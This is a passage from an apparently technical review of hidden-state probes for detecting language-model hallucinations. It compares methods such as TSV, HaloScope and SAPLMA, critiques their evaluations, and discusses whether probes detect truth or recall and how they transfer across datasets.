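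A confidence filter then keeps the 128 answers whose assigned labels agree best with the detector's probabilities, as measured by cross-entropy (the mismatch in the last column of the table). If the filter kept two of the four answers, it would keep the first two and discard the two whose labels the quota had forced. The filter thus partly undoes the quota's effect, which helps explain why the choice of quota makes little difference. On TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B, assuming equal numbers of true and false answers gave an AUROC of 83.2 (on the 0–100 scale, as for all of Park and colleagues' scores), and using the actual proportions gave 84.3. Park and colleagues also credit the filter for this stability.

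Of the 128 labels the filter selected on TruthfulQA, 95.3% were correct, and on TriviaQA 89.1% were correct. When Park and colleagues flipped correct labels until a quarter were wrong, the AUROC on TruthfulQA fell only from 84.2 to 81.3. The unlabelled answers added 3 to 5 points on each of four datasets, so most of the performance comes from the labelled examples.

### HaloScope

The idea of learning from a model's unlabelled answers comes from *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024), an earlier detector by the same group. *HaloScope* collects last-token vectors for many answers, subtracts their average, and uses singular value decomposition to find the directions along which the vectors vary most. It scores each answer by its squared distance from the average along the top k of these directions, giving more weight to directions with more variation. It then labels answers above a threshold "false"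 and the rest "true", and trains a small neural network to tell the two groups apart.

The score assumes that errors are a minority and lie far from the centre. Suppose true answers have the value 0 along the top direction and false ones the value 5. With eight true answers and two false ones, the average is 1, and the squared distances from it are 1 for the true answers and 16 for the false ones. With five of each, every squared distance is 6.25, so the score can't separate them. With two true and eight false, the true answers get the higher error score. A small model can easily give mostly false answers to hard questions, as Llama-2-7B did on TriviaQA in Kossen and colleagues' tests.

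The top directions may also reflect something other than truth, just as contrast-consistent search can pick up other prominent features. To guard against this, Du and colleagues use 100 labelled validation questions to choose HaloScope's layer, number of directions and threshold. HaloScope therefore needs labels for tuning, though not for training.

In 2024, HaloScope had an AUROC of 78.6 on TruthfulQA with the chat version of Llama-2-7B, compared with 81.0 for a fully supervised probe and 61.3 for contrast-consistent search. Later scores were mostly lower. In *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran it on two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It scored between 55.7 and 58.1 on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. HaloScope's first author also co-wrote that study, so bias against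 the method is unlikely to explain the low scores.

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) also report that HaloScope performed near chance on answers that models generated freely, while SAPLMA, the supervised network of Azaria and Mitchell, reached 0.91. But their version of HaloScope only scores how badly a few directions reconstruct a hidden state. It omits the classifier that Du and colleagues train on top, so the result is weak evidence about the original method.

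### The 2025 results

Park and colleagues use HaloScope's test design. They hold back a quarter of each dataset for testing and 100 questions for validation, and treat the rest as unlabelled. An answer counts as true if its BLEURT similarity to the reference exceeds 0.5. They train the vector on 32 labelled answers for TruthfulQA and 64 for each of the other datasets: TriviaQA, SciQ (science questions) and NQ Open (a version of Natural Questions). The AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B are below.

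| Detector | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 45.3 | 69.1 | 59.6 | 56.7 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 66.4 | 60.1 | 77.1 | 62.6 |
| Perplexity | 71.4 | 76.3 | 52.6 | 50.3 |
| HaloScope | 70.6 | 76.2 | 76.1 | 62.7 |
| SAPLMA, all training answers labelled | 78.2 | 83.7 | 77.3 | 62.8 |
| TSV, 32 or 64 labelled answers | 84.2 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 76.1 |
| TSV, all training answers labelled | 85.5 | 87.2 | 88.6 | 78.0 |

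On TriviaQA, TSV matched SAPLMA using 64 labelled answers, while SAPLMA used more than 7,000. Labelling all the training answers on TruthfulQA raised TSV's score by only 1.3 points. With only eight labelled examples, TSV did noticeably worse.

TSV did not outperform SAPLMA on every benchmark. On Qwen2.5-7B, TSV scored higher on TruthfulQA (87.3 against 81.7) but lower on TriviaQA (79.8 against 82.0). With Llama-3.1-70B, TSV's AUROC was 76.6 on TruthfulQA and 75.0 on SciQ, both about ten points lower than with the 8-billion-parameter model, though SAPLMA and HaloScope also did worse on the larger model. Lee and colleagues found the opposite trend with size for supplied answers.

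The single vector may matter less than how Park and colleagues train it. They applied the same training procedure to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds small trainable matrices to a model's weights. With Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA scored 83.6 on TruthfulQA and 82.0 on TriviaQA, 0.6 and 2.0 points below TSV. But LoRA has 3.4 million trainable parameters, compared with about 4,000 for TSV. Training and testing TSV on this model took about 0.1 GPU-hours in total.

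### The ablation without the vector

To test whether the vector was necessary, Park and colleagues left it out and kept the prototypes. The AUROC on the four datasets fell to between 50.8 and 54.1, close to chance, and unlabelled answers didn't help. They conclude that reshaping the hidden states is critical.

That conclusion is too strong if it means that the unsteered states carry no usable signal, because SAPLMA and HaloScope scored 78.2 and 70.6 on TruthfulQA using unsteered states of the same model. The running average better explains the drop. Each of the 20 updates in the first phase keeps 99% of a prototype's old value, so the random starting value still has a weight of 0.82 (0.99^20) at the end, more than four times the weight of the data. The difference between two mostly random prototypes is a mostly random direction, and scores along it will be near chance whatever the hidden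 states contain.

With the vector, the random start does much less harm, because training can move the hidden states towards the prototypes wherever they are. So the ablation shows that this particular scoring step fails without steering. A more informative baseline would have been a difference of means or a logistic regression, fitted to the same 32 answers at the best layer. SAPLMA is not a substitute for this baseline, because it has three hidden layers and was trained on several hundred labels.

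### Labels, layers and the size of the test

The figure of 32 labelled examples does not include the validation set. For each dataset, Park and colleagues choose the layer for the vector by its performance on the 100 validation questions. For Llama-3.1-8B they chose layer 9 for TruthfulQA and NQ Open, 8 for SciQ and 4 for TriviaQA. For Qwen2.5-7B the choices ranged from 4 to 11. Repeating this on a new kind of question would require 132 labelled answers for a dataset like TruthfulQA and 164 for one like the others. These totals are still small, but 132 is about four times the advertised 32, and a rival probe could have used the extra 100 answers for training.

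They also tuned the strength, concentration, learning rate and other training settings on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B, then used the same values everywhere. The headline score of 84.2 therefore comes from the same model and dataset they used for tuning. The gains on the other datasets owe less to tuning.

TruthfulQA is also small. It has 817 questions, of which about 204 are in the test set. With that few answers, an AUROC of 84 has a standard error of roughly three points. The ±0.2 that Park and colleagues report beside it is the variation across three random seeds. The 6-point lead over SAPLMA here is suggestive. The 13.3-point lead on NQ Open, which has about 900 test answers, is much better evidence for the method, although it shrinks to 5.9 points with Qwen2.5-7B.

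The scores vary more with the correctness labels than with the random seed. Park and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation with GPT-4o instead of BLEURT as the judge.

| Model and dataset | SAPLMA, BLEURT | SAPLMA, GPT-4o | TSV, BLEURT | TSV, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 70.7 | 84.2 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SciQ | 77.3 | 72.6 | 85.8 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 81.7 | 67.7 | 87.3 | 87.2 |
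| Qwen2.5-7B, SciQ | 81.5 | 79.6 | 82.0 | 85.6 |

TSV stays ahead in all four rows, so its advantage doesn't depend on BLEURT. But its score on TruthfulQA with Llama falls by nine points, more than its lead over SAPLMA, while its score with Qwen hardly changes. Nothing in the method explains why the choice of judge affects Llama's score so much more than Qwen's. On a test set of this size, part of the gap between 75.1 and 87.2 may be due to chance.

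### Transfer from TruthfulQA to TriviaQA

A vector trained on TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 79.8 on TriviaQA, compared with 84.0 for a vector trained on TriviaQA itself. The transferred vector still beat HaloScope trained on TriviaQA, which scored 76.2, and was about level with SelfCheckGPT, which scored 80.2. SelfCheckGPT requires no training but needs several sampled answers.

The two datasets differ in content, but both contain questions with short answers, and Park and colleagues used the same prompt for both and used BLEURT to label the answers. The result is encouraging for a detector trained on one kind of short question and used on another. It doesn't extend to long answers, which Park and colleagues name as a limitation. TSV gives one score to a whole answer, so they suggest splitting a long text into short question-and-answer pairs and scoring each one.

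### Re-runs and variants

Zhang and colleagues, whose HaloScope results appear above, also ran TSV on their two reasoning models, using labels from a Qwen3-32B judge. This is not an independent replication, because they share an author with Park and colleagues too. They also report results for a plain supervised probe on the unsteered hidden states of the same models, which is close to the comparison missing from the original ablation. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MATH-500 contains harder ones.

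| Dataset | Qwen3-8B, probe | Qwen3-8B, TSV | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, probe | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, TSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 78.7 | 77.1 | 69.4 | 69.5 |
| TriviaQA | 86.6 | 89.7 | 48.8 | 85.7 |
| GSM8K | 77.9 | 83.2 | 72.6 | 78.3 |
| MATH-500 | 67.0 | 63.1 | 68.9 | 63.2 |

TSV no longer leads on TruthfulQA. It scores clearly higher than the plain probe on GSM8K with both models and lower on MATH-500 with both. Its huge lead on TriviaQA with the DeepSeek model is over a probe that scored below chance. Something probably went wrong in fitting that probe, since the same kind of probe reached 86.6 with the other model. On this evidence, steering sometimes scores a few points higher than a plain probe and sometimes a few points lower.

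Zhang and colleagues' method, answer-agreement representation shaping (ARS), also reshapes hidden states but needs no correctness labels. They add random noise to the hidden state at the end of the model's reasoning, let the model write six alternative answers, and check which ones agree with the original. A trained linear map then pulls the vectors of agreeing answers together and pushes the others away. Using the reshaped vectors raised the score of contrast-consistent search from 66.9 to 86.6 on TruthfulQA with Qwen3-8B. Because ARS trains on whether an answer stays stable under noise, an error that the model repeats despite the noise would look like a correct answer, a weakness that sampling detectors share.

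In *TPA*, an outside group, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), tested TSV on detecting answers that conflict with a supplied passage, so their results are weak evidence of how well it detects errors of memory. On RAGTruth, a collection of such answers, TSV had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.81 across five models and scored lower than NoVo, a detector based on the size of attention heads' outputs, on all five. In the results for a second dataset, Dolly, the older detectors' figures are labelled AUROC but are probably some other statistic, because one is −0.0089 and an AUROC cannot be negative. TSV's apparent wide lead over most rivals on Dolly may therefore not be real.

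*Logical Consistency as a Bridge* also uses TSV as a baseline, but sets the decay rate of the prototypes to 0.9 instead of 0.99, so they follow the data about ten times faster. Combining TSV with the model's judgment of its own answer improved the results in most cases.

None of these studies repeats the 2025 experiment with the same models, datasets and settings, and there seems to be no independent replication of the 84.2 result. HaloScope has been used more in other work, including Li and colleagues' benchmark, though two of HaloScope's authors also worked on that benchmark.

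*Steer-to-Detect* (2026) uses the same von Mises–Fisher clusters and running-average prototypes to learn a steering vector that separates texts written by people from texts written by language models. The training objective needs only two labelled groups and contains nothing specific to truth. A vector trained on correctness labels will therefore separate whatever distinguishes those labels in the training answers, including any pattern common to the judge's mistakes.

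## Whether hidden states show truth or recall

A language model's correct answers may differ from its false ones mainly in how much the model has learned about the subject. A model that has seen thousands of pages about a person will often answer questions about them correctly, while a model that has seen none will mostly guess wrong. A probe trained on correctness labels could therefore score well by detecting familiarity with the subject. The shift in means that linear probes rely on would look much the same whether it reflected truth or familiarity.

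Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that probes mainly detect whether a model is recalling something it has learned. They base their case on errors that do involve such recall. Text about Barack Obama often mentions Chicago, so a model may say he was born there, although he was born in Honolulu. This is an associated error, because it comes from a strong but misleading link to the subject. If the model has learned nothing about a Brenda Johnston and says she was born in Portland, the error is unassociated.

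(Their example of the same link giving a correct answer is that Obama studied in Chicago. That is another associated error. He worked and taught there, but he went to college and law school in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.)

### How the errors were sorted

Cheang and colleagues took facts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth from Wikidata, a public database, and turned them into 12,293 unfinished sentences such as "The name of the father of X is". LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 completed each one. A program compared the names or dates with the database, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, judged the answers that did not match directly.

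To sort the wrong answers, they ran each sentence a second time with attention from the subject's tokens blocked, so that the model had to continue without information about X. They then compared the next-token probabilities P from the normal run with the probabilities Q from the blocked run, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½ (P + Q) and KL(P‖M) = Σ P log(P/M)

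Suppose the model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.9 and one alternative 0.1. If blocking the subject reverses these figures, the divergence is 0.53 (with base-2 logarithms). If it only changes them to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.01. The threshold is the average divergence over all correct answers. Wrong answers above it count as associated, and the rest as unassociated.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
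|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Only 16% of LLaMA's errors are associated, but the share depends heavily on the popularity of the question's subject, which Cheang and colleagues measured by monthly Wikipedia page views. Among the least popular subjects, 94% of the answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among the most popular, the figures were 34% and 14%, so associated errors made up 29% of all errors. People probably ask about famous subjects more often than obscure ones, so 16% probably understates the share of associated errors in actual use.

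### What the labelling builds in

Associated errors depend on attention to the subject by definition, so it is unsurprising that blocking this attention changes them about as much as it changes correct answers, as Cheang and colleagues acknowledge. They also corrupted the hidden states of the subject's tokens and, separately, those of the sentence's last token. Neither intervention was used in the labelling. Both had a large effect on correct answers and associated errors and a smaller one on unassociated errors.

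They treat these results as independent confirmation, which overstates the independence of the first. In a sentence like "The name of the father of X is", only one word follows the subject. Corrupting the subject's hidden states can therefore change the next token only through attention from that last word, the same channel that the labelling step blocked. The intervention on the last token is a better check.

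The geometry of the hidden states is more informative. At layer 25 of LLaMA, the last-token vectors of different unassociated errors were fairly close together, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. The average was about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, because information about each subject had pushed the vectors apart. Some of this also follows from the labelling, but the labelling would have allowed associated errors to form a region of their own, and they didn't. The silhouette coefficient, which is near 1 for well-separated clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.40 between unassociated errors and correct answers and 0.002 between associated errors and correct answers.

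The sorting rule could also make associated errors look easier to detect than they are. It counts an error as associated only if its divergence is above average, but keeps all correct answers in one group whatever their divergence. If half of the correct answers fall below the average and the rest are distributed like the associated errors, divergence alone separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.75. A probe could pick up some of this difference without detecting whether an answer is true.

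### Detection and refusal

Cheang and colleagues trained separate detectors for each kind of error on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, and tested them on 200 of each. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B, averaged over five random splits.

| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
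| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The last row uses only page views, with no model. Page views reached 0.87 on unassociated errors, so looking up how famous the subject is achieves most of what a probe does there. On associated errors, page views and answer probability were useless, and the best probe reached 0.69. With its threshold at 0.5, that probe caught 60% of the associated errors and wrongly flagged 32% of the correct answers, compared with 87% and 8% for unassociated errors.

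Sampling did not help much either. When Cheang and colleagues generated five answers per question and measured their agreement, the AUROC was 0.84 for unassociated errors and 0.62 for associated ones. A strong association tends to produce the same wrong answer again, and EigenScore misses these repeated errors.

The difference also mattered when training a model to decline questions it would get wrong. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of LLaMA to refuse on 1,000 unassociated errors and another to refuse on 1,000 associated errors. They also trained both copies to keep the original answers to 1,000 questions the model had answered correctly. On new questions, the first copy refused 82% of the unassociated errors, while the second refused 33% of the associated ones. The first copy was no more likely to refuse associated errors (28%) than questions it should have answered (29.5%).

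### Right answers that the model does not give

By contrast, Orgad, Toker and colleagues argued in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) that a model's hidden states can favour the right answer even when the model usually writes a wrong one. They also changed the position of the probes, training linear probes on the last of the "exact answer tokens", the tokens that decide whether an answer is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford". The researchers used a language model to find these tokens in long answers.

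On TriviaQA with Mistral-7B-Instruct, probing at the exact answer tokens instead of the end of the answer raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85. Part of the gain came from ignoring irrelevant words, since the AUROC for the lowest raw score of any answer token also rose, from 0.63 over the whole text to 0.75 over the exact answer tokens. With the base version of Mistral-7B, which is not instruction-trained, the lowest token probability within the exact answer reached 0.85 and the probe 0.84, so the hidden states added nothing there.

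Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and grouped the questions by the pattern of answers. One group contained questions that the model answered with the same wrong answer at least half the time. On TriviaQA, a probe identified these questions with an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.67, depending on the model, compared with 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew many different answers. This fits Cheang and colleagues' result, although repeated errors are not the same as associated errors. On Winobias, which tests whether a model can tell which person a pronoun refers to, the AUROC for repeated errors was 0.79 to 0.90, so the difficulty may be specific to recalling facts.

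Orgad and colleagues had the probe pick, from 30 sampled answers to each question, the one it rated most likely to be correct. Asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the right answer, once, and the probe picked Blaenavon. On questions where one wrong answer dominated but at least one sample was correct, letting the probe choose raised accuracy from 11% to 53%. This is evidence that a model can encode the right answer even when it usually gives a wrong one.

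Identifying such questions requires already having the right answers, so the overall figures matter more. Across all of TriviaQA, choosing answers with the probe raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 63% to 71%, while choosing the most frequent answer gave 67%. With the base model, the probe's choices scored 62%, compared with 63% for the model's ordinary answers and 65% for the most frequent answer. The probe replaced some of the base model's wrong answers with right ones, but it also rejected right answers to questions that the model mostly got right.

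Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this idea into a definition. For each question they collect correct and incorrect candidate answers and compute the fraction of pairs, one correct and one incorrect, in which a scoring method puts the correct answer higher:

K = (pairs with the correct answer ranked higher) / (all pairs)

K is close to an AUROC calculated within a single question, except that ties count as failures. A model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its hidden states gives a higher average K than every score based on its output probabilities, by a statistically significant margin.

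One example is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. These are the scores for Gemma-2-9B.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Self-evaluation | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
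| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The model's probability of writing the answer is higher for the correct candidate in three pairs. Self-evaluation scores the correct candidate higher in five, and the probe does so in all eight.

Gekhman and colleagues ran this test on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers per question. They trained a linear probe on separate questions. The probe gave a higher K than any output-based score in all twelve combinations of three models and four relations. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma. Self-evaluation was always the best output-based score, so asking these models to check an answer already shows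 a good part of the gap between what they write and what they can rank.

More surprisingly, in 9% of the questions the model failed to produce the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong candidate once Gekhman and colleagues added it by hand. A probe that had only learned which answers the model is likely to produce would have ranked it near the bottom. Choosing the probe's top-ranked answer from the 1,000 samples still raised accuracy only modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% with the right answer added wherever it was missing, but that requires someone to supply it.

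*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes a similar split. It found that one probe can recover the right option while another recovers the option the model will choose, and that these options often differ.

### Comparisons across questions and within one

These findings conflict less than the titles suggest, because the two groups compare different things. An error detector has to compare answers to different questions. Gekhman and colleagues compare answers to the same question, so the model's familiarity with the subject is the same for every answer and cancels out.

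Suppose a probe's score is the sum of a large part that reflects how much the model has learned about the subject and a small part that reflects truth. A wrong answer about Obama might score 5.0 and the right one 5.5, while a correct answer about a less famous person scores 4.0. The probe ranks the two Obama answers correctly, but it scores the wrong one above the correct answer about the other person. In the Volvo example, the probe also ranks all the candidates perfectly, but it gives even the best one a probability below 0.5, so a detector with the usual cut-off would flag every answer.

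Gekhman and colleagues warn that classifying single statements may reflect uncertainty, since a model can represent an answer as doubtful without having learned the right one. So Cheang and colleagues are probably right that recall accounts for most of what error detectors pick up on factual questions. But their evidence does not rule out a truth signal in hidden states. The last-token probe reached 0.69 on associated errors, where answer probability was at chance, though the sorting rule may explain part of that. Their probe also read only the last layer, while Orgad and colleagues got their best results from middle and later layers at the exact answer tokens. Ranking the right answer against an associated error for the same question, such as Honolulu against Chicago, over a large set of questions would settle the matter. The Volvo question is one such case, but Gekhman and colleagues picked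 it as an illustration.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, raise a different objection, that much supposedly hidden knowledge is visible in the model's output scores. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. It answered "yes" all 1,200 times, although half of the conclusions did not follow. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures it had not seen in training. The gap between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no", which requires no training, had an AUROC of 0.887. These scores put the cases in roughly the right order but were shifted so far towards "yes" that the model never answered "no". Correcting the cut-off raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the probe's advantage in AUROC shrank to 0.008.

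This explanation does not account for the gap Gekhman and colleagues found, because their probe beat self-evaluation at ranking answers to the same question, and adding a constant to every self-evaluation score leaves that ranking unchanged. The explanation is a bigger problem for claims based on single answers. When Villuri and colleagues let models write answers freely, a baseline using ten features of the visible text matched or beat the hidden-state probes, and labeling correctness with simple rules created a false probe signal. Orgad and colleagues used such rules for all but one of their datasets, although they checked the labels by hand.

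### Probes on a model that did not write the answer

If hidden states reveal what the model that wrote an answer has learned, a probe on a different model should do worse. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, tested detection without access to the model that wrote the answer. A separate observer model only reads a passage, a question and the finished answer. The detector averages the observer's hidden states over the answer's tokens at a middle layer, reduces the average to 512 numbers, and applies logistic regression.

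One probe was trained on 15,090 answers from RAGTruth, in which people had marked claims that the supplied passage did not support. On 2,700 test answers written by six models, including GPT-4, its AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894 with four observer models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Leaving the answers of one of the writing models out of the training data changed the result by about 0.02 at most. Asking the same observer models directly whether an answer contained unsupported claims gave an AUROC of only 0.418 to 0.728, though with a single untuned prompt.

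The detector never receives the writing model's hidden states, so it cannot be detecting that model's knowledge or doubts. The observer doesn't need to have learned the facts either, since the passage is in the input. The task is to compare an answer with a passage, and the two can agree even when the passage is wrong. The success of *Grounding Probes* therefore provides little evidence about whether hidden states reveal factual errors made from memory. Rathmayr and colleagues also did not probe the writing models' own states, so it is unknown how much performance is lost by leaving them out.

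*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports that probes trained on one model's text also detect errors in other models' text, and attributes this to features of factuality that do not depend on the model. In *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), detectors that read the hidden states of a 1.7-billion-parameter model located the start of errors in Mistral-7B's text at least as well as detectors that read Mistral-7B's own states, though both scored low. In *HACK* (2025), however, a probe trained on a generic dataset caught fewer of a model's errors than one trained on a dataset specific to that model.

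Much of the transfer could arise because models trained on similar text learn a lot about the same famous people and little about the same obscure ones. One model's hidden states can then be used to predict which questions another will get wrong. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) describes a test designed to remove this effect. The researchers trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Over all the questions, probes on another model's states did about as well as probes on the model's own. But two models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so predicting one model's success mostly predicted the other's.

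Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because the two models' labels there are exact opposites and a probe could score well by inverting the other model's signal. A model's own states predicted its correctness better than the other model's states did in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, by about 5%. In mathematics, a model's own states gave no advantage. Scores were much lower than on the full test sets, because these questions are near the limit of what the models have learned.

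The factual advantage shows that part of the signal is specific to the model that answers. This fits the recall explanation well, because whether a model has stored a fact depends on its training, whereas a mathematics problem is about equally difficult for all three models.

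## Probes moved to new datasets, prompts and tasks

A probe that mainly detects recall learns to recognize it from one kind of question, but the hidden states for a well-remembered trivia answer and a well-founded "yes" may be quite different. In most of the probe experiments above, the training and test questions came from the same dataset. A working detector would face dataset shift constantly, because users' questions, prompts and answer formats differ from those in any training set.

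Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, give the most systematic account of what happens when probes are moved. Earlier papers tended to change the feature, labels, prompt and classifier together, which made it hard to tell which had raised the score. Srey and colleagues varied them separately, on five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets. TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA have short factual answers, BoolQ and StrategyQA have yes-or-no answers, and CommonsenseQA and ARC are multiple choice. They used about 1,000 questions from each dataset, four fifths of them for training.

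### Nineteen features and one linear probe

Srey and colleagues computed 19 features from the same answers and trained a linear probe on each. Some are raw hidden states, such as the last token's vector from the last layer or the average vector over all of an answer's tokens and all layers. The lookback ratio compares each attention head's attention to the input with its attention to the answer so far. Another feature is the ten highest next-token probabilities, averaged over the answer.

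Internal variance, the most compressed feature of interest, consists of three numbers. The first measures how much the layers' average vectors differ in direction. The second applies the EigenScore formula to the layers of a single answer instead of to several sampled answers. The third is the average entropy of the next-token probabilities.

| Feature | AUROC, same dataset | Another dataset, same task | Another task |
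|---|---|---|---|
| Average hidden state | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Last token, last layer | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Attention to the two preceding tokens | 0.812 | 0.774 | 0.530 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.753 | 0.639 | 0.588 |

The first column averages all five models, while the other two use only Qwen-3-8B, so a difference of a point or two between columns means little.

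On the dataset the probes were trained on, simple features worked best. More elaborate ones, such as the distance of an answer's vectors from those of correct answers, did far worse (0.648). Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network improved results for the weak features but hardly changed them for the strong ones, consistent with what Lee and colleagues found on supplied answers. With Qwen-3-8B, the probes reached a useful level at about 128 to 256 labelled answers, and more labels added little.

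None of the 19 features is the last token's vector from a single middle layer, which many probe papers use. Probes on the raw hidden states might therefore do somewhat better than the table shows, at least on the dataset they were trained on.

### Another dataset and another task

Seven datasets give 42 ways to train on one and test on another. Ten of these pairs stay within a task, such as TriviaQA to SciQ, and probes on raw hidden states lose only about three points on them. Park and colleagues tested their separator vector on the same easy kind of transfer, from TruthfulQA to TriviaQA.

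The other 32 cross from one task to another, and here the strong features perform much worse. The lookback ratio is the best feature within a task but close to chance outside it, probably because the form of the answer changes. After a one-letter answer, an attention head has almost no answer text to look back at, whatever information the model encodes, so a ratio that helps detect a doubtful name in a trivia answer may be uninformative in a multiple-choice one. The larger classifiers generally transferred worse than the linear probe, presumably because they fit more of the training set's peculiarities.

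Internal variance hardly changes, at 0.746. Srey and colleagues also describe the top token probabilities as robust, but their results don't support this for transfer across tasks, where that feature scores 0.588 and the average hidden state scores 0.640.

Using only three numbers as input protects a probe from learning a dataset's quirks. With one number, however, a linear probe learns little more than whether a high value is a good or a bad sign, and it can get this backwards. Reversing a score turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a, so a probe on entropy alone that scored 0.389 on other datasets of the same task must often have had the sign wrong. Srey and colleagues attribute the log-determinant's rise from 0.529 on its training dataset to 0.661 across tasks to the same instability, since probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same answers in nearly opposite orders.

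The three features work surprisingly well together, given that none scores above 0.661 across tasks on its own. The ranking of the features changed substantially on Gemma-3-12B, so internal variance's lead may be partly specific to Qwen.

### Long answers about 500 entities

Benchmarks still resemble each other more than they resemble ordinary use, so Srey and colleagues set up a harder test. They asked three models to write up to 512 tokens about each of 500 people, artworks, books, cities, events, inventions, landmarks and films. One language model split the texts into single claims and another judged each claim true or false, yielding roughly 500 to 1,000 claims per subject area.

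One set of probes was trained on the roughly 7,000 short answers from all seven benchmarks, and another on 256 claims from one set of biographies. The figures below are average AUROCs over the eight subject areas absent from both training sets.

| Detector | Qwen-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden state, trained on benchmarks | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Internal variance, trained on benchmarks | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
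| Internal variance, trained on biographies | 0.641 | 0.584 | 0.661 |
| Entropy of the next-token probabilities, no training | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |
| EigenScore, five samples | 0.585 | 0.554 | 0.614 |

Plain entropy, which needs no labels, did as well as the internal-variance probe or slightly better on all three models (fourth row). Entropy is one of the three inputs to internal variance, so the 7,000 labelled answers and the two hidden-state numbers added nothing on average. The probe on raw hidden states, the strongest kind on benchmarks, was barely above chance. Srey and colleagues conclude that probes trained on benchmarks make a reasonable starting point when nobody has labelled the target data. That is fair, but these results weaken the case for choosing such a probe over entropy.

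Even a small shift in the data can lower a probe's AUROC. A probe on Qwen's last hidden state, trained on 256 claims from biographies, had an AUROC of 0.782 on other claims from the same set. Its AUROC was 0.647 on biographies of other people, where the prompt was "Tell me a bio of" instead of "Tell me a paragraph bio of". Part of that drop may come from the labels, because the judge had reference texts for the first set and only its own knowledge for the second. The judge accepted 33% of Qwen's claims in the first set and 67% in the second.

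Some of the scores are also noisy. Gemma's claims about books were 95% correct, which leaves only about 29 false ones to detect.

Srey and colleagues then had a different model read the finished claims. Probes on Qwen-3-4B, reading text by Qwen-3-8B, reached 0.687 with internal variance, compared with 0.681 for Qwen-3-8B's own states. With Gemma as the reader, they reached 0.643. As in the earlier experiments with outside observers, probes can use a reader's states instead of the writer's, but how well this works depends on the reader.

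### A shortcut in RAGTruth

A drop in performance under distribution shift raises the question of what the probe had learned. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found an embarrassing answer for one widely used benchmark in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*.

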